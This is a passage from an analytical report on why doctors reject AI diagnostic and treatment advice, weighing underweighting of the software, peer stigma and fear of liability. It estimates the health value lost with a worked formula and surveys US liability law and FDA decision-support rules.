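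### Giving the software too little weight

The most detailed evidence on q comes from a study of chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose old cases. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

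The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, the gap between their own estimates and the system's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but they did not become more accurate on average. To find out why, the researchers estimated how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence. In simplified form:

odds after seeing the AI's estimate = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26

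The AI evidence is the factor by which the system's estimate should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who combined two independent sources correctly would have both exponents equal to 1. With an exponent of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by less than two.

The radiologists also treated the software's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a shadow misleads both, their agreement adds no evidence. This error can make a radiologist revise an assessment too much or in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the software's estimates helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found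 that participants gave the AI too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues considered whether liability could explain the pattern. A radiologist who fears being sued over a missed disease might raise her estimate of its probability when the software's estimate is higher, but refuse to lower it when the software's is lower. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the software rated a disease very unlikely, and doing so made them more accurate. That counts against this form of legal caution. The experiment could not show how a real lawsuit would affect treatment, because the cases were old and no patient could sue.

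### Information the software lacks

It is sometimes sensible to reject AI advice. The AI system in the X-ray experiment was not trained on clinical histories, which include the referring doctor's concerns, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. When radiologists saw this information, their average error fell by 4 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the software alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, while an ideal reader who combined its estimate with a radiologist's judgement would be more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

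A doctor with relevant information of her own will sometimes reject advice that turns out to be right. Suppose a patient's history makes the software's diagnosis only 30 per cent likely. A doctor who rejects that diagnosis in ten such patients will be wrong about three of them on average, even though rejecting it was the better choice each time. A hospital's records would show those three as overrides of correct advice, but neither better training nor a change in the law ought to remove them.

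The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Removing the fear of lawsuits would not correct how radiologists weigh the AI's estimate.

### Opacity, familiarity and workload

Doctors often say they distrust software that cannot explain its output. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* reports a survey that asked doctors what to do when an AI system and doctors disagree. Respondents were reluctant to side with the AI even when they could assume it was more accurate. When the two were equally accurate, 72 of 162 favoured the doctors' opinion and one favoured the AI's. When the AI was more accurate, 29 of 160 favoured the doctors, 18 favoured the AI and 108 wanted a third opinion.

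Explanations may do little to stop clinicians from wrongly rejecting AI advice. In a 2023 JAMA experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points from a baseline of 73 per cent. Adding an image that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the software brought the total gain to 4.4 points. The experiment did not measure trust, but it gives little reason to expect simple explanations to prevent most wrongful rejections.

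Experience with a system seems to matter more. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. Malpractice law is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the fall.

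Within the same hospital system, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Differences in skill, patients, attitudes to AI and fear of being sued could all contribute. The decline over time may also have occurred because the software improved or because radiologists felt legally safer once their colleagues routinely agreed with it. The study's summary figures do not separate correct flags from false alarms.

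A heavy workload could lead doctors to ignore AI advice because checking it takes time, or to accept it because disagreeing takes longer. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI estimates slowed radiologists by only 4 per cent. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians are more likely to rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have a high workload. In the lung clot study, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled while rejections fell. That is consistent with the agency's warning, but greater trust in the software would produce the same pattern.

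### What colleagues think

A doctor may also worry that using AI will make her look less capable. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to judge a doctor who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions of the story.

| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) |
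|---|---|---|
| Did not use it | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used it to check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used it as the main aid to the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The clinicians who responded thought much less of a doctor who relied on generative AI. They did not think the tool was worthless, since they rated it as moderately useful for making sure that clinical assessments are accurate. Doctors depend on colleagues for referrals, so those with a reputation for relying on software could lose patients even if nobody ever sued. However, the invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who chose to answer may have had stronger views than the rest.

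Worry about reputation therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm their own views, which Price and his co-authors considered the legally safest use. A hospital that sees doctors using AI this way cannot conclude that the law is the cause.

The German doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment were more tolerant, rating acceptance of the unconventional dose as highly as acceptance of the usual one. In their scenario, the AI system was the hospital's default tool and doctors used it routinely. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins also thought an AI system customised for their institution would be more useful than a general one. Official adoption may therefore reduce the stigma, but the two experiments asked different questions, and a doctor can consider a colleague's decision reasonable while still thinking less of the colleague for needing help with it.

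### What doctors say about liability

In *Referring Physicians Prioritise Transparent AI in Radiology*, 25 per cent of respondents chose clear responsibility and liability as the main requirement for trusting AI, while 56.3 per cent chose transparency. In interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 participants worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two others thought AI could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision.

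These answers are weak evidence that liability causes doctors to reject advice. A doctor can sincerely object to unclear liability and still make the same decisions once the rules are clear. Worry about liability can also lead doctors to accept advice, as it did for the three interviewees. Doctors who have to name their main requirement in a survey must also separate concerns that overlap. For example, a doctor may want transparency because she distrusts hidden reasoning, or because she would have to explain the decision in court.

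Most doctors in the survey on disagreements wanted a third opinion, but their motive is just as ambiguous. Two of the ten doctors whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed described protecting themselves by consulting other specialists before prescribing. Another doctor might ask a colleague simply to get the diagnosis right.

Even an accurate account of a doctor's reasons does not show what she would have done without one of them. Suppose an AI recommends a higher dose, and an oncologist refuses it both because she thinks it has only a 40 per cent chance of being right and because she fears a lawsuit. She may truthfully give both reasons. But if wrongly giving the higher dose and wrongly refusing it would harm the patient equally, she would have refused it anyway, so her fear of a lawsuit did not change the decision.

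### An experiment that varied responsibility

A better test would randomly vary doctors' liability and record whether they follow the AI. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) came close by varying what they told doctors about responsibility. They randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The doctors diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, they saw GPT-5.2's opinion and reasoning, and could revise their answer if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

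| Responsibility for the diagnosis | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about it (control) | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic": reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups. This somewhat supports the idea that responsibility makes doctors resist AI advice. Telling doctors they were fully responsible had little effect on accuracy compared with saying nothing, perhaps because doctors already assume full responsibility.

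Accepting more advice did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower in the equal group than in the control group, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.07). The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than all the others. Liu and Wu suggest that a reminder at the moment of disagreement makes doctors check more carefully, whereas shared responsibility may let them leave some of the thinking to the software. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so this explanation is untested.

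The experiment tests suppression only indirectly. The statements carried no threat of a lawsuit, and examination questions have accepted answers, so correct advice matched expert consensus. The estimates are also imprecise, with only 24 doctors in each group. A study of suppression would need to give doctors correct advice that most experts would reject, and credibly vary what the doctors stood to lose.

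*Discrete choice experiments* could also measure how much liability matters. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 such studies of health AI published up to March 2026. Five included responsibility as a feature, and it was the most important feature in two of them, one Danish and one Singaporean. All five surveyed patients or the public. The studies of clinicians covered features such as accuracy and response time, but none measured how clinicians trade accuracy against legal responsibility.

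### Blame for both errors

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice. In Jabbour's experiment, some clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased AI models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that difference could be due to chance. A reform that made doctors more willing to accept every recommendation would prevent some suppression but also allow more of these errors.

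Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors are blamed for both kinds of mistake. Myers called the resulting burden "almost superhuman," according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which doctors must rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the outcome. According to the article, the strain could lead to burnout and further medical errors.

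A doctor who can be blamed both for wrongly accepting AI advice and for wrongly rejecting it will not necessarily reject unconventional advice. In the earlier model, equal penalties cancel out once she has seen the advice, although they can discourage her from consulting the software. Liability pushes her to reject advice she has seen only if she is blamed more for wrongly accepting it than for wrongly rejecting it, and the double-burden argument does not show that she is.

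### Decisions with little risk of a lawsuit

Sweden compensates injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. Insurance, not the doctor, pays for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided. Patients can also go to court, but Swedish law generally makes the employer responsible for an employee's mistakes. A national inspectorate can still criticise doctors, and a separate board can put them on probation or withdraw their licence.

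The Stockholm radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial worked under this system, and they still recalled women flagged only by the software far less often than women flagged by a single radiologist. Fear of paying damages is an unlikely explanation. Fear of discipline is harder to exclude. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Britain's General Medical Council, which can remove doctors from practice, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI.

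American judges cannot be sued for damages over their rulings, yet they often depart from algorithmic advice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of scores that predict reoffending. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but they systematically treated young defendants more leniently than the scores implied. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. These judges had a goal that the algorithm ignored, so their departures were not necessarily mistakes. Doctors may also reject AI advice for this reason when a patient cares more about avoiding side effects than about living slightly longer.

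Judges can face public blame even though they are immune from lawsuits. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, compares bail decisions that Kentucky judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that these recommendations gave judges cover from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Similarly, a doctor who could not be sued might still want a recommendation she could point to if a patient died.

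Professional Go players don't risk harming a patient or being sued when a move fails. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best human players, professionals made better decisions and played more previously unrecorded moves. Experts will evidently adopt unconventional ideas when they risk little by doing so.

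Freedom from liability is only one possible reason Go players accept unconventional AI moves. A player can also test a move against a program hundreds of times before using it in a tournament, and every game ends with a clear result. An oncologist cannot treat the same patient twice to compare doses. The Go study therefore suggests that the ability to check unconventional advice, like protection from lawsuits, might lead doctors to accept more of it.

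### How much rejection would remain

The breast screening study in London gives a rough idea of how many overrides have nothing to do with lawsuits. Pairs of readers reviewing old mammograms overruled about 80 of the software's 105 correct flags on cancers that doctors had found only later. If readers in a live clinic rejected the same 80 for the same reasons, fear of liability could suppress at most the other 25. In the lung clot study, radiologists rejected 12 per cent of positive findings by the second year. That figure covers all reasons for rejection and includes false alarms, so fear of liability could have suppressed at most 12 per cent of the findings.

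Neither figure applies to a fivefold dose of a cancer drug, where the fear of a lawsuit and the other obstacles are probably both greater. Suppose again that 10 per cent of patients need the higher dose, and that an oncologist weighs the software's evidence as the radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment. The table shows what she would believe after the software recommends the higher dose.

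| Software's accuracy | Chance that the higher dose is right | What the oncologist would believe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 92% | 32% |

With these weights, she would refuse the higher dose at all three levels of accuracy even if nobody could sue her, so abolishing liability would change nothing until she gave the software more weight. If she learned to weigh the evidence correctly, a strong fear of liability could still make her refuse the advice of the 95 per cent accurate system. The weights come from chest X-rays and may be quite wrong for drug doses, but the calculation shows how giving the software too little weight and fearing liability can each be enough to block the same good advice.

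Most of the rejection researchers have measured so far would therefore probably remain if liability vanished, at least at first. More of it might disappear over time, because radiologists bring habits from ordinary practice into an experiment, and some of those habits may have begun as legal caution. Doctors who trained without that caution might judge unfamiliar advice more fairly.

Hospitals could separate the causes better by asking doctors, before they decide whether to follow the advice, how likely they think it is to be right. If a doctor thinks the advice is probably wrong, refusing it is unlikely to be suppression. If doctors often refused advice they thought was 70 per cent likely to be right, fear of liability would be a plausible cause, although worry about their reputation or about making a more dangerous error could have the same effect.

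## Estimating the value lost

Nobody has measured how much patients lose when fear of liability leads doctors to reject good AI advice. But the loss is a product of several quantities, and researchers have measured some of them. Even a rough calculation shows which of the unknown ones matter most.

### The formula and an invented example

The estimate multiplies five quantities:

1. the number of decisions in which an overseer receives AI advice
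2. the share of that advice that departs from expert consensus
3. the share of those departures that overseers reject
4. the share of those rejections that would not have happened without liability pressure
5. the average net value of following the advice that liability led overseers to reject

The net value of the rejected advice is p × B − (1 − p) × H, where p is the chance that the advice was right, B is the patient's gain if it was right, and H is the harm if it was wrong.

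All the numbers in this example are invented. Doctors make a million decisions with AI advice, and the advice departs from expert consensus in 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. Doctors reject half of those recommendations, and liability causes a fifth of the 10,000 rejections, or 2,000. Following the advice would gain the patient 0.10 healthy life-years (about five weeks in full health) if it is right and lose the patient 0.08 (about four weeks) if it is wrong.

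If p is 60 per cent, the average net value of following the advice is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.028 life-years. Suppressing correct advice in 1,200 cases loses 120 life-years and rejecting wrong advice in 800 cases saves 64, so liability causes a net loss of 56 life-years. If p is 40 per cent, the average net value is −0.008 life-years and liability saves 16 life-years in total. Liability has no net effect when p is H / (B + H), or about 44 per cent.

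A doctor who judges the odds accurately and cares only about the patient would refuse advice with less than a 44 per cent chance of being right, even if nobody could sue her. Liability raises her threshold, so the extra advice she refuses has a better than 44 per cent chance of being right and is worth following on average. Liability can therefore save life-years only when doctors trust the AI system too much or have another reason to depart from customary care, such as a higher fee.

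### Which inputs have evidence

Researchers can count how often AI advice departs from what doctors would do, but the rate depends heavily on the task. In the German screening programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied, alerts contradicted a radiologist in 0.9 per cent of examinations. In Stockholm, the software alone flagged 3.4 per cent of mammograms. Treatment advice can differ more often. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports that 23 of 90 recommendations departed from German guidelines, 14 of them in major ways. Many of the major departures concerned further treatment that the guidelines left optional, so doctors might have disagreed about those cases too.

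Evidence also supports the example's rejection share of one half. The German radiologists rejected 52 per cent of the alerts they saw.

Nobody has measured what share of the rejections of correct AI advice is due to liability. The London mammogram study suggests a limit for one task. Even if a live clinic rejected all 105 correct flags on later cancers, liability could explain only about 25 of those rejections (24 per cent), because readers in the study rejected the other 80 or so when they faced no risk of a lawsuit. The share could be higher for an unusual drug dose. Where jurors blame doctors more for ignoring software than for following it, liability reduces rejections, so the share is in effect negative.

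The 30 to 50 per cent convergence that Frakes found under national standards cannot fill this gap, because it is a share of the difference between state and national rates, not of rejected recommendations. In the earlier example, closing 40 per cent of that difference took a state from 25 caesareans per 100 births to 23, a change equal to 2 per cent of births and 8 per cent of the state's caesareans. Neither of those percentages is a share of rejected recommendations either. Some of the convergence may also have come from learning instead of liability.

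### Why rejected advice is probably worse than average

A study of ear disease allows a direct comparison of accepted and rejected advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, then to diagnose them again three months later with an AI system's diagnosis shown. The participants' first diagnosis had differed from the system's in 499 cases. They accepted the system's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right in 96 per cent of those they accepted. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, so the system was right in at most 71, or 68 per cent.

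That upper limit was 83 per cent for the junior trainees, 58 per cent for the professors and 53 per cent for the senior trainees. The more experienced doctors apparently rejected more of the bad advice and less of the good, though the groups were small.

Breast screening shows the same pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the Google software used in the London study on 115,973 mammograms. Its figures imply that about one flag in seven was on a woman who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. Among the flags that the London readers overruled, the figure was about one in 26. But the readers' extra information sometimes misled them. Warren and colleagues report that earlier mammograms were available for three-quarters of the correct flags that readers overruled, compared with about half of all the cases they reviewed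 with AI. When readers had earlier mammograms and overruled a correct flag, they said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of cases.

In the formula, p is the accuracy of only the advice that doctors rejected because of liability. This advice is probably better than the advice they would have rejected anyway, since they would otherwise have followed it. It is probably worse than the advice they accept despite the legal risk, because liability leads them to reject the most doubtful recommendations first. The accuracy of all rejected advice is therefore a plausible lower limit for p, and the accuracy of all advice that departs from consensus is a plausible upper limit.

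Doctors can also be poor judges of which advice to reject. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of the gullet condition Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16 per cent of decisions and wrong ones in about 5 per cent, so about three-quarters of the suggestions they rejected were right. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a similar problem at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, where clinicians often ignored the software's most serious alerts, although reviewers found these generally to be of high quality.

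These figures come mostly from conventional advice, and tests that score advice against expert opinion can't measure p for unconventional advice. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, so the specialists' answer was correct by definition. The problem is clearest in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, which tested an AI system for newborn care in Kenya. Experts judged its recommendations against the national protocols and rated 75 per cent correct, 15 per cent partly correct and 10 per cent incorrect, so a recommendation that improved on the protocols would have counted as an error.

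### How much harm wrong advice does

In breast screening, following wrong advice usually means recalling a healthy woman for more tests. Each false alarm does limited harm, but there can be many. Jeff Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that radiologists recalled 7.2 per cent of women after standard mammograms. Recalling every woman the AI software rated at elevated risk would have raised that to 14 per cent, and adding those at intermediate risk would have raised it to 41.8 per cent.

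The software and radiologists also tend to raise false alarms for different women. Hall's *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (2025) describes a smaller study of three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists and software each raised false alarms in 10 per cent of examinations. Of the examinations with a false alarm, only 13 per cent had one from both. A clinic that acted on every flag from either would therefore have had false alarms in about 18 per cent of examinations.

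A low p can still justify following the advice if H is small enough. Following every flag the London readers overruled would have done more good than harm if finding one of those cancers earlier was worth more than about 25 unnecessary recalls. Because the software often marked the wrong place, the true number of unnecessary recalls per useful warning is probably higher.

Wrong treatment advice can do much more harm. Experts checked the Kenyan newborn system's answers to 40 complicated questions about doses and fluids and found four incorrect and six partly correct. Most of the discrepancies concerned adjustments for the weight of extremely premature babies, who have little margin for error.

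*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A doctor who adds the system's suggestions to her own plan is less exposed to omissions, so the overall rates probably overstate the harm from accepting advice that departs from consensus.

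The same researchers ran a randomised study with 101 doctors, who often left out useful suggestions from the AI system. If the doctors had adopted every suggestion, including the bad ones, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the system's. The advice they left out was therefore worth following on balance, at least by the standards of the specialists who wrote the scoring rules. The result may not hold for other systems. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that error rates in AI treatment recommendations varied widely between models, and that superficial changes in how a patient's case was presented often made the advice worse.

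### Putting numbers on a treatment that departs from custom

The septic shock study is a better guide to B and H for unconventional treatment. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when a patient's treatment matched the software's rule. About 41 per cent of patients in the main validation data died. If the rule caused the whole difference, following it would prevent roughly five deaths per 100 patients. If each prevented death added five healthy years, a figure chosen only for illustration, B would be 0.25 life-years per patient.

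Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, advise caution about such a large effect. The records lacked important information, such as whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An unrecorded factor could explain the entire result if it was linked to a 46 per cent difference in both treatment and deaths.

Murray and colleagues also cite randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Their combined estimate is a 5 per cent lower risk of death, with a plausible range from 13 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. If each survivor again gains five healthy years, the central estimate gives a B of about 0.10 and the pessimistic end of the range gives an H of about 0.08, the values used in the invented example. However, the trials tested the drug, not the software's rule for when to start it.

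*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed two of the same databases and found no clear effect from adding vasopressin early. In the larger database, the estimate was 1.6 more deaths per 100 patients, with a plausible range from 7.8 fewer to 5.5 more. Patients who received vasopressin were sicker at the start, which could have hidden a benefit.

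Here p is largely the chance that the rule works at all. If it does not, it may be wrong for most patients at once. The invented loss of 56 life-years is then an average of two very different outcomes. Liability causes a loss of 200 life-years if the advice is right for all 2,000 patients, and saves 160 if it is wrong for all of them.

### Advice that nobody tries

The formula counts the loss to the patient whose doctor rejected the advice, but later patients can lose too. If no doctor follows an unconventional recommendation, nobody learns whether it works, and doctors have no reason to change their customary practice. Eisemann and colleagues note this problem in older screening data. When only the software would have flagged a woman, doctors never called her back for tests, so researchers often don't know whether she had cancer. Long follow-up can reveal a missed cancer, but not how a patient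 would have done on a drug she never received.

Trying advice can be worthwhile even when p is below the break-even point. Suppose an AI system recommends the same unusual treatment for 20,000 patients a year, with a 40 per cent chance that it is right for all of them and a 60 per cent chance that it is wrong for all of them. With the example's B and H, treating 1,000 patients would lose eight life-years on average. If the results show whether the advice is right, doctors can then drop the treatment or give it to the other 19,000. Those patients would gain 1,900 life-years in the first year if the treatment is right, so the expected gain is 760 life-years.

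If doctors follow the advice only for patients they select, their results will have the same weaknesses as the septic shock records. A randomised trial can give a clearer answer, so liability does the most damage to learning where nobody runs one. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares two rules for adding vasopressin. One starts it when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs is still low, and the other waits until that dose is four times higher. Each hospital switches between the rules, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. The trial does not test the AI system's own rule, but it should show whether starting earlier helps.

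### Rare gains, extra tests and better systems

An average value for B can hide a few very large gains. In the example, 1,200 of the rejected recommendations were right. Suppose 12 of them would each have given the patient eight more healthy years, and the rest only 0.02. The average is still about 0.10, but 1 per cent of the cases account for 80 per cent of the benefit. A researcher who examined 100 of the 1,200 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 12. She would then put B at 0.02 and conclude that liability had saved 40 life-years, when it had lost 56.

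*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* shows how rare the gains can be. Adding software to two human readers sent 861 more of 15,356 examinations to a panel and led to 149 more recalls. Ten of the additional women recalled had cancer, and nine of those cancers were invasive.

The formula also treats every decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more tests when the software contradicted them. More testing can recover much of the benefit of a correct diagnosis, at some cost, but it is less likely to show whether a patient needs five times the usual dose.

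Better AI has two opposing effects on the loss. Rejected advice is more often right, so each rejection loses more value, but doctors also trust the system more and reject its advice less often. Suppose p rises from 60 to 80 per cent while the rejection share falls from 50 to 20 per cent, a proportional fall like the one in the lung clot study. The net value of each rejected recommendation more than doubles, to 0.064 life-years, but the number of liability-caused rejections falls from 2,000 to 800. The total loss falls only slightly, from 56 to 51 life-years. The loss would rise if better systems also departed from consensus more often.

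### Low, middle and high scenarios

The scenarios below apply to a million decisions and leave out the loss of learning. They combine measured values with guesses, so they illustrate a range and do not forecast a result.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that departs from consensus | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Departures rejected | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Rejections due to liability | 5% | 10% | 30% |
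| Chance that the rejected advice was right (p) | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Gain if right (B), in healthy life-years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Harm if wrong (H), in healthy life-years | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Healthy life-years lost to liability** | **−2** | **19** | **about 3,000** |

In the low scenario, the software disagrees with doctors about as often as it does in breast screening. Liability has little effect, as one would expect if doctors believed that jurors would judge them about equally for accepting or refusing unconventional advice. Doctors trust the system slightly too much, so the little advice that liability blocks is harmful on balance.

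In the middle scenario, doctors judge the odds accurately. If the liability pressure for a failed departure is as large as B, it raises their threshold from 44 to 64 per cent, and a p of 55 per cent is about halfway between the two. The liability share of 10 per cent is a guess, chosen to be well below the London limit.

The high scenario is closer to intensive care or cancer treatment, where AI advice may differ from usual practice much more often. The rejection share comes from the London readers, who overruled about three-quarters of the correct flags on later cancers. The p of 65 per cent comes from the virtual clinic that Zeltzer and colleagues studied, where the software's advice was better in about two-thirds of the visits in which either the software or the doctor was clearly better. That figure is probably too high for this scenario, because the advice there was mostly conventional.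 B assumes the vasopressin rule works as well as the original study suggested. The liability share of 30 per cent is a guess, set above the London limit because a failed drug treatment probably frightens doctors more than an unnecessary recall does.

Averaged over all one million decisions, the middle estimate is a loss of about ten minutes of healthy life per decision. The high estimate is a little over a day, or about 160 times as much. Liability share accounts for a factor of three in this difference, the number of departures for a factor of five, and the net value of the advice for a factor of seven. Good trials of unconventional AI advice would therefore narrow the range more than a precise estimate of how often liability causes doctors to reject it.

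## Who bears the liability, and how reforms would change the decision

Legislators can change who pays for a medical mistake before unconventional AI advice has been tested in trials. Several current proposals would do so, and each would change what a doctor risks by accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Their effects depend on who is liable now and whether the advice reaches the doctor.

### How the law divides liability now

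Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states, health care providers who use an AI tool are liable if a patient is harmed during its use (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Providers include hospitals as well as doctors, and a patient can sometimes sue the developer too. The table draws on *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, a health-policy overview.

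| Defendant | Legal basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Malpractice: care below the professional standard | Prescribes a harmful dose that the software recommended |
| Hospital, for its staff | Vicarious liability: an employer pays for an employee's negligence | An emergency doctor misinterprets a sepsis alert |
| Hospital, for its own conduct | Negligence in choosing a system, maintaining it or training staff | Buys a blood pressure system trained on young people for mostly elderly patients |
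| Developer | Product liability: a defective design or an inadequate warning | Software makes a catheter keep destroying heart tissue |

The developer is usually the hardest of the three to sue. In many states the patient must show that a workable alternative design existed, and courts have been slow to treat software as a product. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's failure caused his injuries. Another court upheld an award in the catheter case.

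Doctors have had little success shifting liability to the sources they relied on. Courts have let patients sue practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not ask for a complete history. They have also been reluctant to reduce a doctor's liability when a drug company's warnings were inadequate. These cases did not involve AI, but they suggest that an oncologist who gave a fivefold overdose could not escape liability just by showing that the software had recommended it.

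Hospitals and developers can divide the cost of liability by contract. In an *indemnity clause*, one party promises to cover the other's legal costs and damages. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. An indemnity may determine who pays, but the patient can still sue the doctor, who then faces the lost time, stress and damage to her reputation.

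### Advice that never reaches the doctor

A developer that fears lawsuits or regulators can build a system that rarely departs from consensus. US device regulation gives it a reason to do so. Software that counts as a medical device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

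- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without dictating it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance favours information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed papers. The FDA says these sources reflect knowledge and practices that are supported by evidence and widely accepted in the medical or scientific community. In one example, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a report and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against that software, but it will regulate the software as a device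 if the diagnosis rests on information that cannot be traced to accepted sources. A heart-risk calculator likewise becomes a regulated device if it adds genetic data with no established relevance.

A developer can therefore avoid FDA review by limiting its system to advice with an accepted source. A treatment that few doctors use could still qualify if good trials support it, because the condition concerns evidence rather than majority practice. A recommendation of 75 milligrams of bevacizumab based on patterns that no oncologist had noticed probably could not qualify.

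Regulating software as a device does not prohibit it from giving advice that departs from expert consensus, and FDA review might produce evidence that a doctor could use in court. Some of the systems with the best evidence are devices regardless of the condition on sources. Software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images. Software for urgent decisions, such as when to start vasopressin in septic shock, is a device because the doctor has too little time to review its reasoning.

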